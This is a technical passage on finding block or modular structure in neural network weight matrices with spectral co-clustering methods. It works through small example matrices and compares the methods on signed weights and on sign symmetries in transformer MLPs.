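The eigenvectors that Filan and colleagues compute are the p's and q's of this matrix, already divided by the square roots of the degrees. They then run k-means once on all the units. Apart from the number of vectors, this is Dhillon's algorithm applied to B. A unit in a middle layer has a single coordinate vector that reflects both its incoming and outgoing weights, and a group can extend through several layers. Before training, these networks had normalized cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 for twelve groups, compared with 11 for equal groups in an evenly connected graph.

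The argument fails for a network with a connection that skips exactly one layer, because such a connection joins two odd or two even layers. A transformer's residual stream consists of skip connections, but if we leave out attention and treat the stream as one shared set of units, the MLPs still form a bipartite graph. For GPT-2 small, which has twelve MLPs, this graph has 36,864 hidden units on one side and the 768 stream coordinates on the other.

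## Singular-vector methods for blocks that do not pair off

The normalized cut gives output and input units labels from a single list, so each output group has exactly one input group as its partner. A layer's weights need not follow that pattern. In the following matrix of absolute weights, the upper two output units read only from the two left inputs, the middle two read only from the two right inputs, and the lower two read equally from all four:

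```
4 4 0 0
4 4 0 0
0 0 4 4
0 0 4 4
4 4 4 4
4 4 4 4
```

The matrix has two input groups and three output groups: left readers, right readers and mixed readers. Each left or right reader has degree 8, each mixed reader and each of the four inputs has degree 16, and the total weight is 64.

### What forced pairing does to the third group

With two groups, Dhillon's method has to put the mixed readers with either the left or the right readers. Their coordinates lie exactly halfway between the two sides, so the assignment depends on the starting centres of k-means. If they join the left readers, the 16 units of weight between the mixed readers and the right inputs count as leakage, and the in-group share is 48/64, or 0.75. An analyst would see a group of four output units with a little leakage and miss that two of them depend equally on the left and right inputs.

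Asking for three groups can separate the mixed readers, but then no inputs remain to pair with them. All of their weight crosses group boundaries, so the in-group share falls to 0.5. Even though every output unit is now in the right group, the normalized cut worsens from 0.53 to 1.67, not far below the 2 that three equal groups score in an evenly connected matrix.

Dhillon's rule adds another problem because, for three groups, it uses the second and third pairs of singular vectors. This matrix is a sum of only two patterns, so its third singular value is zero. For this matrix, any input singular vector with a singular value of zero must give different values to at least one pair of inputs with identical weights, so k-means may put those inputs in different groups.

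The second singular pair nevertheless contains the right groups. After division by the square roots of the degrees, it puts the left readers at 0.177, the right readers at −0.177 and the mixed readers at 0, with the inputs at 0.125 and −0.125. Clustering the two sides separately, with three groups for the outputs and two for the inputs, recovers all five groups. The average weight between each output group and each input group then describes the whole matrix:

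| | Left inputs | Right inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Left readers | 4 | 0 |
| Right readers | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed readers | 4 | 4 |

### Step-shaped singular vectors

In *Spectral Biclustering of Microarray Data*, Kluger, Basri and colleagues (2003) built a method that clusters rows and columns separately. Their tables recorded the activity of genes (rows) in tissue samples (columns), and they considered it impractical to require as many gene groups as sample groups. They modeled each entry as a noisy product of a level that is constant within each block, a row factor and a column factor. The row and column factors can hide the blocks, so the method first rescales the matrix to remove these factors.

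The small matrix illustrates why singular vectors are used. If its left inputs have the value 1 and its right inputs −1, and each output unit takes the average of its inputs' values, weighted by its own weights, then the left readers get 1, the right readers −1 and the mixed readers 0. Averaging back in the same way gives the left inputs 0.5, because half of their weight goes to left readers and half to mixed readers, and gives the right inputs −0.5. This is the original pattern at half its size, so the pattern belongs to a singular pair of the normalized matrix with σ² = 0.5. In a matrix with blocks, some singular vectors therefore form a staircase when their entries are sorted, with one step per group.

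Kluger and colleagues offer three normalizations. The simplest gives the same normalized matrix as Dhillon's method. Another alternates row and column rescaling until all rows have one common sum and all columns have another. The third takes logarithms, $L_{ij}=\log A_{ij}$, and subtracts the row and column averages:

$$K_{ij}=L_{ij}-L_{i\cdot}-L_{\cdot j}+L_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here a dot stands for an average over that index. Logarithms turn the row and column factors into added constants, which the subtraction removes. This version has no trivial first pair of singular vectors, so the analyst keeps the first pair. However, it needs strictly positive entries, which rules out the small matrix above. In a trained layer, a weight very close to zero would become a large negative entry and could dominate the result.

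To find the staircases, Kluger and colleagues sort the entries of each of the six leading singular vectors, try every position for the steps, and keep the vectors that a staircase fits best. For the 3,072 hidden units of GPT-2 small's layer, there are 3,071 ways to place one step and about 4.7 million ways to place two. They search several vectors because the one with the largest singular value does not always show the groups. In some artificial matrices, the useful vector had a small singular value, typically when the blocks differed by less than the spread of the entries within a block. Finally, they use k-means or normalized cuts to group the units by their coordinates in the best two or three vectors.

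On data from patients with three kinds of lymphoma, the alternating normalization separated the patients perfectly, and the simple one misplaced two. On leukemia data, k-means on two vectors made three errors, compared with four in the study that published the data. In a set of brain tumours, one of the five types did not form a cluster. Singular vectors of the raw tables separated the patients less well. Only the patients had known types, so these results do not measure whether the gene groups were right.

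### Random blocks with known answers

Kluger and colleagues did not prove how many units their method would misplace. To answer that question, one needs a model in which the true groups are known. Rohe, Qin and Yu (2012), in *Co-clustering for directed graphs*, proposed the stochastic co-blockmodel, in which output unit i belongs to group $y_i$, input unit j belongs to group $z_j$, and an edge joins them with probability $B_{y_i z_j}$, independently of all other edges. The two sides may have different numbers of groups. The small matrix has the same pattern as a model with

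$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

if we count each 4 as an edge. A degree-corrected version multiplies each probability by a factor for the output unit and a factor for the input unit, so units in the same group can have very different degrees.

Their algorithm, DI-SIM, has four steps:

1. Add a constant τ to every degree, by default the average degree, and compute the normalized matrix with these larger degrees. This keeps units with very few edges from dominating the singular vectors.
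2. Take the first K pairs of singular vectors, where K is the smaller of the two numbers of groups.
3. Scale each unit's K coordinates to length one. In the degree-corrected model, units of one group have coordinates that point in the same direction but differ in length, so this step brings them together.
4. Run k-means on the output units and the input units separately, each with its own number of groups.

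For the side with fewer groups, Rohe and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\text{share misplaced}\;\le\; c\,\frac{K\ln\big(4(m+n)/\varepsilon\big)}{N\,\sigma_K^2\,\ell^2\,(\delta+\tau)}$$

where N is the number of units on that side, $\sigma_K$ is the K-th singular value of the expected normalized matrix, ℓ is the length of the shortest coordinate vector before scaling, δ is the smallest expected degree and c is a constant. The theorem requires δ + τ to exceed 3 ln(m + n) + 3 ln(4/ε). A large τ satisfies this condition even if some units have almost no edges, but it also shrinks $\sigma_K$, so the average degree still has to grow with the network.

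The side with more groups has a weaker guarantee, because the method must fit its groups into fewer dimensions than there are groups. The bound for that side contains an extra factor of 1/γ², where γ is the smallest distance between the suitably scaled connection patterns of any two of its groups. In the small matrix, γ is about 0.54, the distance between the mixed readers and either of the other output groups, so the factor is about 3.4. The factor grows without limit as the mixed readers' connection pattern approaches that of the left readers.

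Rohe and colleagues also applied the method to the neural wiring in the rear part of the male worm *C. elegans*. They looked for seven sending groups and seven receiving groups, and ran k-means once on both sides so that the labels would match. Of the 25 nodes in one sending group, ten were not in the matching receiving group. A hidden unit in an artificial network also has two roles, with a row of incoming weights in W and a column of outgoing weights in $W_2$. Filan and colleagues cluster the graph of a whole network, which gives each hidden unit one label for both roles, whereas separate clustering can show that a unit's incoming weights place it in one group and its outgoing weights in another.

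### Blocks of weights instead of edges

An edge in the co-blockmodel is either present or absent, but a dense layer has every possible edge. Qing and Wang (2021), in *Community detection for weighted bipartite networks*, keep the blocks but allow entries other than zero and one. The entries are independent and can follow any distribution, as long as each entry's expected value depends only on its row group and column group. Expected values can be negative, so the model applies to W itself as well as to its absolute values.

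Their basic algorithm computes the singular vectors of the matrix without normalizing it, keeps as many pairs as the smaller number of groups, and runs k-means on each side. A second version first scales each unit's coordinates to length one, to allow for differences in degree. For both they bound the error within the worst group. If the groups on each side are equal in size and the entries vary normally with standard deviation s, the bound for the side with fewer groups simplifies to a constant times

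$$\frac{s^2}{\rho^2}\cdot\frac{k_1^3k_2\,\log(m+n)}{\sigma_{\min}^2\,\min(m,n)}$$

where $k_1\le k_2$ are the numbers of groups, ρ is the largest absolute block average, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the table of block averages after division by ρ. The shorter side of the matrix limits the accuracy. For GPT-2 small's layer, log(m + n)/min(m, n) is about 0.011. If the block averages were only a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights, s²/ρ² would be 100, and the expression would exceed 1 even before counting the groups. Unless the unstated constant is small, the theorem promises nothing about blocks that weak.

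The theorem also requires that no entry lie too far from its expected value and that the table of block averages have full rank. For GPT-2 small's layer, the limit on entries is about 19 standard deviations, so a few extreme weights can violate it. A layer with three input groups and three output groups fails the rank condition if the third output group's averages are the mean of the averages of the first two, even though all three groups are distinct.

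Qing and Wang tested the method on artificial matrices with two row groups and three column groups. With normally distributed entries of both signs, their algorithms made fewer errors than DI-SIM and two related methods. But DI-SIM cannot handle negative entries, so they first added a large constant to every entry. This makes the entries nearly equal in relative terms, which puts DI-SIM at a disadvantage.

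For edges that are either present or absent, *Exact Community Recovery in Bipartite Networks* (Qing, 2026) proves the stronger result that its algorithm places every unit in the correct group with probability approaching one as the network grows. The algorithm starts from $AA^{\top}$, whose entry for two rows is the number of neighbours they share. It sets the diagonal to zero, because a row's overlap with itself adds noise and no information about its group, and then clusters the leading eigenvectors. The result requires enough edges, sufficiently balanced groups and clearly different connection patterns, but it allows the number of groups to grow with the network.

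This theorem covers only the side with fewer groups, or both sides if the numbers are equal. On the side with more groups, exact recovery of all of them is sometimes possible, although Qing calls it impossible because the singular vectors have too few dimensions. In the small matrix, a single vector separates three output groups because it takes a different value on each. Having fewer dimensions than groups does make recovery harder in noisy matrices, as the bound of Rohe and colleagues shows.

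All these guarantees assume that the entries are independent once the groups are fixed. Training adjusts the weights of a unit together, so trained weights may well violate this assumption. The guarantees also assume that the matrix has blocks, so they cannot show that a layer has them.

### One small block at a time

So far every unit has had to belong to a group. A layer might instead contain a few small blocks within a mass of unstructured weights. *Biclustering data analysis*, a survey from 2024, distinguishes clustering, which divides all rows or all columns, from the search for local sub-matrices that may overlap. Lee, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Biclustering via Sparse Singular Value Decomposition*, conduct such a search with singular vectors that are mostly zero. They look for a strength s and vectors u and v of length one that minimize

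$$\|W-s\,uv^{\top}\|^2+\lambda_u\, s\sum_i a_i|u_i|+\lambda_v\, s\sum_j b_j|v_j|$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The other two penalize nonzero entries, and the weights $a_i$ and $b_j$ can reduce the penalty for units that fit the pattern strongly. Without penalties, the solution is the first ordinary singular pair.

The algorithm updates u and v in turn. Holding v fixed, it computes Wv, moves each entry towards zero by a threshold, sets entries smaller than the threshold in absolute value to zero, and rescales the result to length one to get u. It then updates v from $W^{\top}u$ in the same way, and repeats both steps until u and v stop changing. The output and input units with nonzero entries in u and v form the block. To find the next block, the algorithm subtracts $s\,uv^{\top}$ from the matrix and starts again on the remainder.

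In the small matrix, the strongest ordinary singular pair has v = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, so Wv = (4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8). A threshold of 5 for the output units reduces this to (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3). If the inputs have no penalty, the first block consists of the mixed readers and all four inputs, and subtracting it leaves the other two blocks unchanged. A threshold below 4 would keep all six output units. The blocks found therefore depend on the penalty, which Lee and colleagues choose with a criterion that weighs the fit against the number of nonzero entries. Errors can also accumulate, because the algorithm looks for each new block in the matrix left after subtracting the earlier ones.

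Lee and colleagues applied the method to the activity of 12,625 genes in 56 people, some healthy and some with one of three types of lung cancer. The first three patterns used 3,205, 2,511 and 1,221 genes, and more than 7,600 genes appeared in none of them. The patterns separated the four groups well, although the algorithm was not given the diagnoses. Each pattern can contain both positive and negative entries, so its genes may form two opposing sets rather than one uniform group. For a weight matrix, an analyst would have to check the signs before calling such a pattern a block.

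### Labels and directions

All the methods above use singular vectors to assign units to groups. This works when a vector is nearly constant on a few units and zero elsewhere, or when it takes a few distinct values across all units. In many singular vectors of weight matrices, the entries instead vary smoothly over all units, so cutting them at a threshold would produce groups with arbitrary boundaries.

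For a vector v of length one, the quantity $1/\sum_j v_j^4$ helps to tell the cases apart. It equals r if the vector has the same absolute value on r units and is zero on the rest. A random direction across the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream gives about 257. A much smaller value means the vector is concentrated on few units, and a value near 768 means nearly all entries have the same absolute value.

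Recent interpretability research mostly treats singular vectors as directions. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. They decomposed the matrix that determines what information an attention head moves. In each pair of singular vectors, one is the direction the head reads from the residual stream and the other is the direction it writes. They name a direction by approximating it as a sum of a few of the model's own vectors for words and phrases. For example, the strongest output direction of one head matched phrases such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The name describes a combination of all the coordinates, and the individual coordinates may have nothing to do with winter.

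Rotating the residual stream can hide a group of coordinates but not a direction. The rotation changes the entries of a singular vector, but everything else that uses the stream rotates with it, so the direction plays the same role in the network.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) come closer to grouping units. They cut the columns of each weight matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B language model into consecutive tiles and decompose each tile separately. They score a decomposition by the average share of the layer's actual output that lies along each of its directions, minus the share for random directions. In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, the tiles scored 0.122 and the decomposition of the whole matrix scored 0.015.

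This result is weak evidence for blocks. The columns of that matrix correspond to hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, so a tile of 512 neighbouring columns is an arbitrary set of units. The score is also biased towards tiles. The default settings give 36 directions. Directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares sum to at most 1 and average at most 0.028. Directions from different tiles can nearly coincide, so their shares can include the same output many times.

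### When singular values coincide

When two blocks have the same singular value, whether a singular vector looks like a label or a direction can be arbitrary. Suppose sparse SVD has removed the mixed readers from the small matrix, leaving two equal blocks, each with singular value 8. On the four remaining output units, one valid pair of singular vectors is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, each concentrated on one block. An equally valid pair is (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, both spread over all four units. The input vectors change in the same way.

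For any two patterns of equal strength, turning both pairs of vectors by the same angle θ leaves the matrix unchanged:

$$u_1'=\cos\theta\,u_1+\sin\theta\,u_2,\qquad u_2'=-\sin\theta\,u_1+\cos\theta\,u_2$$

with the same formulas for $v_1'$ and $v_2'$. When we add $u_1'v_1'^{\top}$ and $u_2'v_2'^{\top}$, the mixed terms cancel and the original sum remains. The matrix therefore cannot determine θ, and software returns whichever angle its algorithm happens to reach.

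The subspace of all combinations of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is the same for every θ. The distances between units are also the same if we use both coordinates, because a rotation preserves distances. k-means on the full set of tied vectors therefore finds the same groups whichever vectors the software returns. If we keep only some of the tied vectors, the groups can depend on which ones it returns, which is how Dhillon's shorter list can fail on four equal blocks. In a symmetric version of the co-blockmodel, with equal groups and the same connection probability between all different groups, Rohe and colleagues show that the second to K-th singular values of the expected matrix are equal, so even with such regular blocks the corresponding individual vectors are arbitrary up to a rotation.

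Near ties have almost the same effect. If the weights in the first of the two remaining blocks rise from 4 to 4.005, and the weights outside both blocks rise from 0 to 0.05, the strongest output vector becomes about (0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49), spread almost evenly over both blocks. The subspace does not change, because both vectors are still constant within each block. It would become unstable only if the next singular value, here 0, came close to 8.

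Kluger's search for staircase vectors still works when several singular vectors share the same singular value, provided they all show groups. Any combination of staircases with the same groups is also constant within each group, although two groups may end up with the same value. But if one of the tied vectors is noise, mixing it with the others can erase the steps. Naming single directions, as Gentile and colleagues do, has the same problem whenever neighbouring singular values are close.

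When singular values are tied, the penalty in sparse SVD can determine which vectors the method returns. In the example of two equal blocks, the concentrated and spread vectors fit the matrix equally well, but the absolute entries of (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 sum to 1.41 and those of (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 sum to 2. The vector that marks a single block therefore has the better penalized score. Because this difference comes from the penalty and not the weights, an analyst who finds concentrated vectors this way should also check whether the ordinary singular values were close.

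## What to do with negative weights

Every real matrix has a singular value decomposition, but Dhillon's normalized-cut method can fail on trained weights because they have both signs. The method divides each entry by the square roots of its row sum and column sum. An output unit with the weights (1, −1) has a row sum of 0, so the division is undefined, and one with the weights (1, −2) has a row sum of −1, which has no real square root. Negative row sums are common. If the weights of GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix were independent and symmetric around zero, about half of the hidden units would have a negative row sum.

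Kunegis remarks that signed weights can go straight into the matrix of a bipartite graph and that any algebraic method then applies. This holds for the plain SVD, but the normalized cut breaks down even when every sum is positive. In the matrix

```
 3 -1
-1  3
```

all row and column sums are 2. Pairing each output unit with its own input gives each group a cut of −2 and a volume of 4, so the normalized cut is −1. Two groups with no connection at all would score 0, which means that the score treats a negative weight between groups as better than no weight. The largest singular value of the normalized matrix is 2, although for nonnegative weights it is always 1. Negative weights also break the link between spectral clustering and random walks, as *On spectral partitioning of signed graphs* (2017) points out, because a step cannot have a negative probability.

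### Two test matrices

Two small matrices separate the possible remedies:

```
opposed signs        separate blocks

 1  1 -1 -1           1  1  0  0
 1  1 -1 -1           1 -1  0  0
-1 -1  1  1           0  0  1  1
-1 -1  1  1           0  0  1 -1
```

In the opposed-signs matrix, the upper two output units both receive $t=x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4$ and the lower two receive $-t$. The outputs form two groups that always respond in opposite ways, but every output depends on every input with equal strength. In the separate-blocks matrix, the first two outputs receive $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. They use the same two inputs, but their rows are perpendicular, so the outputs are uncorrelated when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

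### Absolute values and squares

The simplest remedy is to use absolute weights, $A_{ij}=|W_{ij}|$, as in the earlier sections. The opposed-signs matrix then becomes a table of ones, and its normalized matrix has a single nonzero singular value, which belongs to the trivial first pair, so the method finds no groups. Pairing the upper outputs with the left inputs and the lower outputs with the right inputs gives an in-group share of 0.5, no better than any other division into equal halves. In the separate-blocks matrix, absolute values leave two disconnected blocks with a normalized cut of 0.

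If every input lies between −1 and 1, the inputs outside a group can change an output unit's weighted sum by at most their total absolute weight. Squared weights, $A_{ij}=W_{ij}^2$, measure typical influence instead of this worst case. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the outside inputs' share of the unit's total squared weight equals their share of the variance of its weighted sum. For a unit with weights of 3 and 3 inside its group and 1 and −1 outside, the outside share is 25% by absolute values and 10% by squares.

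Squares give large weights more influence over the grouping than absolute values do. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest tenth in magnitude make up about 26% of the total absolute weight and 44% of the total squared weight. Squares also have an advantage in a transformer, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the squared length of each row, so the output units keep their degrees. But the individual squares do change, so a rotation can still hide column groups.

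In convolutional networks, a small grid of weights connects each pair of channels. Filan and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values in each grid as the edge weight, and found that the square root of the sum of squares gave essentially similar results. They were comparing ways to combine the weights within one edge, so this does not show that squaring every edge weight in a dense layer would also make little difference.

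### Keeping one sign or adding a constant

An analyst could keep only the positive weights, $W^+_{ij}=\max(W_{ij},0)$. In the opposed-signs matrix, this leaves two blocks with nothing between them and an in-group share of 1. The result is misleading because the method discards half of the total absolute weight, including every connection between the groups. A unit with only negative weights would have degree zero and drop out of the graph. Removing negative edges may be reasonable in a social network where they mean two people have nothing to do with each other, but a weight of −1 transmits as much of an input's variation as a weight of 1.

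Adding a constant to every entry, as Qing and Wang did for DI-SIM, also makes the matrix nonnegative. scikit-learn does this to dense matrices, raising every entry until the smallest is zero, but accepts sparse matrices only if they are already nonnegative. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, this shift turns negative connections into absent ones and absent connections into connections of strength 1.

Adding 1 to the separate-blocks matrix produces the wrong groups. The second singular value of the normalized matrix is then 1/3, and its singular vectors put outputs 1 and 4 with inputs 2 and 3, and outputs 2 and 3 with inputs 1 and 4. Each group takes one output and one input from each true block. Together the groups contain only half of the original absolute weight, whereas the true blocks contain all of it. An analyst who wants to group units by connection strength should therefore take absolute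 values before calling the library.

### Positive and negative parts as separate columns

Instead of discarding a sign, one can give every input unit two columns. Let $W^-_{ij}=\max(-W_{ij},0)$ be the sizes of the negative weights. The matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}W^+ & W^-\end{pmatrix}$$

has m rows and 2n columns, or 3,072 by 1,536 for GPT-2 small's layer. All its entries are nonnegative, and each output unit keeps its absolute degree. An input that has no weights of one sign gets a column of zeros, which the analyst must remove before normalizing.

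Since $W^+=(|W|+W)/2$ and $W^-=(|W|-W)/2$, where |W| holds the absolute values, multiplying M by its transpose gives

$$MM^{\top}=\tfrac12\left(|W||W|^{\top}+WW^{\top}\right)$$

Each entry of this matrix measures how similar the rows of two output units are. Splitting the columns therefore averages the similarity of the absolute rows with that of the signed rows. Two outputs with the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have an absolute similarity of 2 and a signed similarity of −2, so the average is zero and the method treats them as unconnected.

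In the opposed-signs matrix, M has two disconnected parts. One contains the upper outputs, the positive columns of the left inputs and the negative columns of the right inputs. The other contains the lower outputs and the remaining four columns. Each input has one column in each part, which is correct because both output groups use it. In the separate-blocks matrix, all remaining columns of an input are in the same part, so the method recovers both blocks. Whether an input's columns are in the same part or different parts therefore helps distinguish separate wiring from opposed signs, but the method doubles the number of columns.

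### The signed matrix with absolute degrees

Another approach keeps the signs in the matrix and uses absolute values only for the degrees. Kunegis, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Spectral Analysis of Signed Graphs for Clustering, Prediction and Visualization*, place two units close together if a positive edge joins them and at opposite points if a negative edge does. For the p's of the output units and the q's of the input units, this means minimizing

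$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|\,(p_i-s_{ij}q_j)^2}{\sum_i d_ip_i^2+\sum_j d'_jq_j^2}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the sign of $W_{ij}$, and $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are absolute degrees. The numerator comes from the signed Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of absolute degrees minus the matrix of signed weights. Unlike the ordinary Laplacian of a signed graph, it never has negative eigenvalues, because every term in the sum is a square.

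The derivation of Dhillon's method carries over. The solutions are the singular vectors of

$$\hat W_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d'_j}}$$

and the ratio again equals 1 − σ. However, giving all units the same value no longer makes the numerator zero if some weights are negative. The first singular pair is therefore informative, and the analyst should keep it.

For a connected graph, the smallest ratio is zero exactly when the graph is balanced, meaning that its units can be labelled +1 or −1 so that positive edges join equal labels and negative edges join opposite ones. *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs. Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016) gives the equivalent condition that no cycle contains an odd number of negative edges. A weight matrix without zeros gives a balanced graph exactly when, for every choice of two rows and two columns, an even number of the four weights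 where they cross are negative.

The opposed-signs matrix is balanced. After normalization, its first singular value is 1 and the others are zero. Both first singular vectors are (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, so their signs give the two groups. Kunegis and colleagues prove that any balanced graph has the same spectrum as the graph of its absolute weights, and the same eigenvectors with each entry multiplied by its node's label. For a balanced matrix, the first singular pair therefore contains the labels, and the later pairs contain any groups that the absolute values would reveal.

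Each block of the separate-blocks matrix contains one negative weight out of four, so neither block is balanced. All four singular values of $\hat W$ equal $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71. Any four perpendicular input vectors of length one are therefore valid singular vectors, so the decomposition does not identify the blocks. Clustering each side separately with all four vectors does not help, because the output units are all equally far from one another, as are the input units.

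The score behind the method has the same problem. Kunegis and colleagues define the signed cut of two groups as twice the sum of the positive weight between them and the negative weight inside them, and multiply this cut by $1/\mathrm{vol}_1+1/\mathrm{vol}_2$. In the separate-blocks matrix, each block contributes at least 1 to the sum, however the units are grouped. Seven groupings with equal volumes reach this minimum, and only one of them is the true pair of blocks.

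Tied eigenvectors also occur in practice. *GEMINI* (2026) uses the signed Laplacian to divide a network into two groups. When several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, it forms a grouping from each one. It tries units with the value zero in each group and keeps the grouping with the best score, but the choice of starting eigenvectors is still arbitrary.

Researchers disagree about whether the signed Laplacian is the right way to handle negative weights. *Signed Laplacian for spectral clustering revisited* argues that the ordinary Laplacian, with signed sums as degrees, is more natural and that its negative eigenvalues help with clustering. The ordinary Laplacian requires no division, so it still works when a sum is zero. It finds the groups in the opposed-signs matrix, but in the separate-blocks matrix its lowest eigenvalue, about −1.24, occurs once per block, and the corresponding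 eigenvectors mainly separate the two units that each negative weight connects.

Mercado, Tudisco and Hein (2017) show in *Clustering Signed Networks with the Geometric Mean of Laplacians* that existing signed methods take some form of arithmetic mean of the Laplacians for the positive and negative edges. These methods can miss the true groups even when one of the two sets of edges has no noise. In their tests, a geometric mean of the two matrices outperformed the existing methods.

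### SPONGE and signed bipartite data

The signed Laplacian asks units joined by a negative edge to take opposite values, which suits two groups. Three groups with negative edges between every pair cannot all be opposite to one another on a line. Cucuringu, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *SPONGE*, report an earlier claim that the method has a fundamental weakness for more than two groups. Their own method scores the positive and negative edges separately and looks for groups that minimize

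$$\sum_g\frac{\mathrm{cut}^+(G_g)+\tau^-\,\mathrm{vol}^-(G_g)}{\mathrm{cut}^-(G_g)+\tau^+\,\mathrm{vol}^+(G_g)}$$

The superscripts show whether a cut or volume counts positive or negative edges, and the two τ's are positive constants that the analyst chooses. A good group has little positive weight and much negative weight on the edges leaving it. The relaxed problem is a generalized eigenvalue problem with two matrices built from the positive and negative edges. SPONGE takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and runs k-means on them. *Regularized spectral methods for clustering signed networks* (2020) analyses a version that first normalizes the positive and negative parts of the graph, each by its own degrees.

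Cucuringu and colleagues note that signs alone can define groups, even if edges are just as frequent between groups as within them. The opposed-signs matrix is an example. With both constants set to 1, its lowest SPONGE ratio is 1/3, and the corresponding vector has one sign on each group. SPONGE also succeeds on the separate-blocks matrix, because three of the four weights in each block are positive. The lowest ratio there is about 0.22 and occurs twice, and each block has a vector with the same sign on all four of its units. SPONGE returns two groups in both cases, so one cannot tell from its output alone whether the groups are weakly coupled.

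Few methods address graphs that are both signed and bipartite. In *Community detection in bipartite signed networks is highly dependent on parameter choice*, Candellone, van Kesteren and colleagues (2024) studied votes by users on news stories and by US representatives on bills. They multiplied the vote matrix by its transpose, which joins two voters by a positive edge if they mostly agree and a negative edge if they mostly disagree. They then ran SPONGE on the voters. For the separate-blocks matrix, the multiplication would erase the blocks before any clustering, because $WW^{\top}$ is zero for every pair of different outputs.

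Candellone and colleagues tested SPONGE on artificial votes with few abstentions and only one true community, and it divided the voters evenly into however many groups they requested. Its results were unstable on sparse votes from a Spanish news site. With three groups, more than 99% of the 11,628 users were in one of them, but with four groups the largest two had 7,087 and 4,496 users. On votes in the House of Representatives, SPONGE recovered the parties well with two to four groups. A dense layer resembles the artificial data without abstentions, where SPONGE was most prone to finding groups that did not exist. Candellone and colleagues also tried a block model that works directly on the bipartite graph, but it failed to recover two true communities. They call for methods designed for such data.

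The basic algorithm of Qing and Wang clusters both the rows and columns of a signed matrix. In simulations with entries of 1 and −1, its errors fell quickly as the average entries of the blocks moved away from zero. But the algorithm's guarantees do not cover a large block whose strong positive and negative weights average to zero, because it has the same expected value as an empty region.

### When the sign of a unit is arbitrary

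A signed method is meaningful only if the signs of the weights are meaningful. For tanh units, the signs are a matter of convention because tanh is odd (tanh(−z) = −tanh(z)). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) shows that tanh has no other nontrivial symmetry of this kind. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) also treats tanh networks as equivalent if they differ only in such signs and in the order of their hidden units.

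GPT-2's hidden units use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and neither function is odd. Their rows in W therefore have meaningful signs. Many newer language models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated MLP, in which each hidden value is a product:

$$h=\varphi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that one can reverse any row of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ if one also reverses the matching column of the output matrix $W_2$. The sign passes through the product unchanged and then cancels. One cannot reverse a row of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ in this way, because it feeds into φ. The same up-projection rows also allow rescaling by positive factors, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes.

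The signs of a layer's inputs can also be arbitrary. Llama and Qwen normalize the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. Sweeney shows that the sign of each coordinate can then be flipped separately without changing the model's function, provided that every matrix reading from or writing to the stream is adjusted to match. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so only allows flipping all the signs at once. Across seven models, reordering coordinates and flipping signs in the permitted ways changed the output scores by at most about 0.0001, whereas flipping individual coordinates in GPT-2 changed them by more than 100.

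Suppose the opposed-signs matrix were the up-projection of a gated model with RMSNorm. Reversing the signs of outputs 3 and 4 and inputs 3 and 4 turns it into a matrix of ones. The model still computes the same function, but the two groups have disappeared. The same can happen to any balanced matrix, because its labels identify which units to reverse to make all the weights positive. Reversals cannot remove the imbalance in the separate-blocks matrix, because each one changes an even number of signs among the four weights where any two rows and two columns meet. Reversals also leave the absolute weights and the singular values of W and $\hat W$ unchanged.

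Reversing a single output unit can split a real group. Two outputs with identical rows have identical coordinates in the signed embedding. Reversing one moves it to the opposite side of the origin, and k-means may then put the two in different groups. SPONGE is also sensitive to reversals. If we reverse outputs 1 and 3 of the separate-blocks matrix, three of the four weights in each block become negative, and k-means on the two lowest vectors no longer returns the blocks.

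A remedy is to group units by the line through the origin on which they lie, so that a point and its opposite count as the same. When Kunegis and colleagues plotted a table of film ratings with the signed Laplacian, the films clustered along such lines. Sweeney used a similar remedy to match the coordinates of two models that differed only by a known reordering and reversal of signs. Matching by absolute correlation recovered all of the coordinates, while matching by signed correlation recovered about half.

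### Coupling or agreement

The treatments give these results when the analyst asks for two groups:

| Treatment | Opposed signs | Separate blocks | Effect of reversing one output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute or squared weights | No groups | Both blocks | None |
| Positive weights only | Two groups, apparently disconnected | Both blocks | Can move or remove the unit |
| Constant added | Two groups, apparently disconnected | Wrong groups | Can move the unit |
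| Separate positive and negative columns | Two output groups that share all inputs | Both blocks | Can move the unit |
| Signed matrix, absolute degrees | Two groups | No groups | Moves the unit to the opposite point |
| SPONGE, both constants 1 | Two groups | Both blocks | Can move the unit |

A search for modules that could be inspected separately should start from absolute or squared weights, because these show which units are strongly coupled. An analyst can then apply the signed SVD within each block to see whether its units respond to the same inputs in the same or opposite direction or, as in the separate-blocks matrix, respond along perpendicular directions. For the up-projection of a gated MLP, this second step must treat opposite units as equivalent.

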